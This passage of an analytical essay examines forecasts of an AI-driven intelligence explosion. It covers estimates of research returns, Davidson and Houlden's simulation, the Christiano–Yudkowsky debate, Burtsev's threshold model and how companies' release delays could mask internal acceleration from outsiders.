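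The answer depends heavily on the measure of efficiency used. The next table divides several estimates of efficiency growth by the same growth in research staff, about 2.4x a year, which Tadepalli takes from data on AI companies. Both growth rates are in logarithms.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.1 |
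| 2.5x | Tadepalli's combination of four estimates | 1.07 |
| 2.7x | All training gains for language models, 2012–2023 | 1.15 |
| 3.2x | Cheaper running of models, after removing hardware gains | 1.36 |
| 4x | Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time | 1.6 |

Most of these values are only slightly above 1. The lowest one matters because a company with a fixed stock of chips might get little from improvements that need ever-larger training runs. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that historical estimates of *r* come from years when compute grew quickly, so they may be too high for a company that can't add chips. They also say the estimates may be too low, because most leave out fine-tuning and better tools around the model, and because a more capable agent may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

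They then calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. They use estimates from three subfields of AI, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

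That speed depends on an unusual assumption. In their formula, doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, while most models assume that it less than doubles the pace. If doubling the researchers made discoveries come only 1.6 times as fast, research would still accelerate with the same *r*, but reaching ten times the pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

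The formula also has to fail eventually, because it implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two months after the first 17 months. Ord shows that progress can accelerate forever without this problem. If each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, later doublings take roughly a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on. These times add up without limit, so progress never becomes infinite by any date. The two kinds of growth could look similar for a while, and economists' usual formula leaves out the kind Ord describes.

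Training runs would make this acceleration show up as steps in capability well before then. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, so six or seven doublings would happen during a three-month run, too late for that run to use. If the next run used all of them, the new model would be about 30 index points better than the last one, or two years of progress at the recent pace.

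### Three years of progress in one

The most detailed forecast is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They simulate what happens after a company fully automates its AI research, which they define as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

| Amount of progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
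|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year" of progress here means the progress that chips and software together produced in a year at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that each supplied half of past progress and that the company gets no more chips. Three years of overall progress would therefore require six years' worth of software progress at its recent pace.

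Three uncertain numbers drive the results:

- *The initial speed-up.* Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence is a survey of only five researchers, whose guesses about overall progress ranged from 2x to 20x.
- *The returns to research.* These lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjustments for limited compute and for AI getting smarter. In about 60% of cases progress accelerates further after the initial speed-up.
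- *The room for improvement.* Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

The forecast also starts from full automation, so the 60% doesn't apply to any particular year, and agents in 2026 are still well short of full automation. It assumes the company never pauses to let people understand what is happening or check that it is safe. Its formula doesn't cap progress when compute for experiments is limited, although the estimates of its inputs allow for some shortage.

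Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the exact numbers, but they do think progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, might be more than ten times as fast, and won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. I find the first two claims reasonable if full automation arrives, but the second would be much less likely if the need to run experiments limits the speedup more tightly.

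The model is also based on smooth trends, so it can't produce a discontinuity from one great discovery. Even so, three years of progress in four months is about 45 index points, and a company might finish only one large training run in that time. If that run delivered most of the progress, the company would see a smooth curve internally, while everyone else would see a single huge step.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. Those forecasts don't assume full automation, so they are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60%.

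### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Doubling effective compute has typically added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency (*r* = 1), because both grew about 3x a year. Under that assumption, progress keeps accelerating only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles the company's research effort, or about 15% more research effort per point.

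The real figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sped up engineering little, if at all. Sixteen points later, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a doubling every 8 points, or about 9% per point. Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on self-reports and labour is only part of the research effort. But it is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each additional point has probably grown. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't strong enough yet but seems to be getting stronger.

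The threshold is uncertain. If software improved 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still grew 3x, then *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster since companies started spending a lot of compute on agents, which would push the threshold back up. So the calculation isn't strong evidence that AI companies are still below the threshold. To allow a better estimate, they would need to publish how fast their software and research inputs are growing.

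Cunningham and colleagues also explain how progress could speed up on well-specified tasks but not on messy ones. AI can improve its own algorithms with only narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, but most of the economy needs broader ones. Progress would then look much steeper on a benchmark made mostly of checkable tasks than it would to most employers.

### Cheaper agents and more capable agents

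Tadepalli's paper splits the feedback into two parts. *Efficiency* is how much research an agent does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks agents can do at all. Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

Two extreme cases show why. Suppose a company's chips can run enough agents to do twice as much work as its human staff. If the agents learn to do every kind of task but don't get cheaper to run, the company can have at most three times its original research labour. Now suppose agents become almost free, but people still have to do half of the research work. With Tadepalli's baseline numbers, research labour could then grow at most about sixfold.

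To estimate how quickly agents learn new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the length AI can handle lets agents take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software and counts only that part, because a company with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't get the rest.

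The central estimates of the returns to research are 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.2, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.5. Both are above 1, but efficiency only barely. When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. Because the ranges are themselves judgements, that figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, which is a more reliable finding.

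This is surprising given how much attention goes to what agents can't do. The method may partly explain it, because someone who completes a ten-hour test task may still be poor at choosing research questions. Besides experiment compute, the paper leaves out the possibility of full automation and of agents that choose research directions better than any person. Leaving out such agents would matter most if a single discovery could make agents much better researchers.

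### Many small insights or one large one

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how often that kind of discovery happens. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already have sped up research and the economy. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within one year. On this view, AI improves through many small gains, and automation makes them arrive faster.

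Yudkowsky thinks one better method could abruptly change the rate of progress. Forethought cites his 2013 argument for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", which draws on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and fairly similar in design, yet humans alone built a technological civilisation. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies constantly try to make every model more useful. I find his reply persuasive for abilities that companies already measure and sell, but less so for research judgement, which they can't measure well.

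The size of the insights matters too. A 1.2x compute multiplier adds about 1.2 points to the index, a 2x multiplier adds about 4.5, and a 10x multiplier adds about 15, which is a year's progress at the recent pace.

If agents mostly find small insights, automation should make the steps between models larger and more even. Suppose small insights arrive at random, with an average of two for each new model. The number would typically vary by about 1.4, or 70% of the average. If agents find four times as many, each model gets eight on average, and the number varies by about 2.8, or 35%.

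If agents also find large insights more often, faster testing and sharing would let more of a 10x insight reach a single model, instead of spreading it over several years. But the insight would stand out less against a steeper trend. With a new model every three months, a 10x insight would make the step between models five times its usual size when the trend is 15 points a year, three times at 30 points, and only 1.4 times at 150 points.

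An insight that makes agents better at research is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, and automation makes it more powerful. A better way to train human researchers takes years to spread through a company, but a company with a better way to train agents can replace all of its agents in a day. The number of agents could also grow very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power for running models could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once agents work at expert level for today's running costs. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all of that computing power. It has at most thousands of human researchers.

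Even a sudden gain in research productivity might not cause a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a new method instantly makes a company's research labour ten times as productive. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and there is no ceiling, software progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast. If software supplied half of past progress, the overall pace rises from 15 points a year to about 31. The next model, three months later, would gain about 8 points instead of 4. Outsiders would probably see a good model rather than a break from the trend. For a much sharper break, the better agents would have to keep finding such methods in quick succession.

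### A threshold without a jump

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction settles down if each neutron leads to less than one new neutron on average and grows exponentially if each leads to more than one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a similar threshold for AI research. Its "reproduction number" measures how much an improvement speeds up later research relative to how much harder later improvements become. Above 1, the effects of each gain grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade.

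Crossing this threshold doesn't make progress jump. If the number rises gradually from 0.95 to 1.05, an extra gain grows by at most 5% per cycle, so it takes at least 14 cycles to double, or three and a half years if each cycle lasts three months. At 1.5, the gain could double in less than two cycles, or about five months. More chips or staff speed this up only until the length of the cycle becomes the limit. An abrupt change in the slope would therefore need both an insight that raises the number a lot at once and a short development cycle.

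Burtsev also points out that companies can cross the threshold together. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 as much further improvement there and 0.4 as much at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but the two together get 1.1 times as much further improvement from each one, so progress accelerates for both. Secrecy could bring the total back below 1.

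This makes the start of self-sustaining progress hard to notice. Burtsev notes that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, for example because a company buys many more chips. It can also feed on itself while looking like ordinary good progress. Feedback above the threshold can also end as the remaining improvements get harder to find. A few steep years on a benchmark could therefore have several explanations. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers selected from leading companies and from academic work on self-improving AI were divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

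### What outsiders see

Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. Smooth progress inside the company could then look like a jump when it releases a model.

Suppose a company's pace doubles to 30 points a year, and its internal models improve evenly. The company releases each model three months after it is ready, so its public models are 7.5 points behind. Over the next year, safety tests and a shortage of chips for customers gradually stretch the delay to nine months. The public models gain only 15 points that year, the same as before the doubling, so outsiders see no acceleration. The internal models are now 22.5 points ahead. If the company then releases its best model, the public gets all 22.5 points at once, which is a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

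| | Start of the year | End of the year | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 7.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Best public model | 0 | 15 | 37.5 |

The public would see a discontinuity even though nobody discovered anything unusual. Conversely, if an insight suddenly makes internal models 15 points better, a company can make the jump look smooth by releasing several weaker versions over the following year.

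Policymakers who rely on public models could easily confuse a jump with a steeper slope. A jump in public scores would be weak evidence of a sudden discovery, and research inside the company could have sped up even if public scores rose smoothly. Internal models' scores and the dates they finished training would distinguish the two cases much better.
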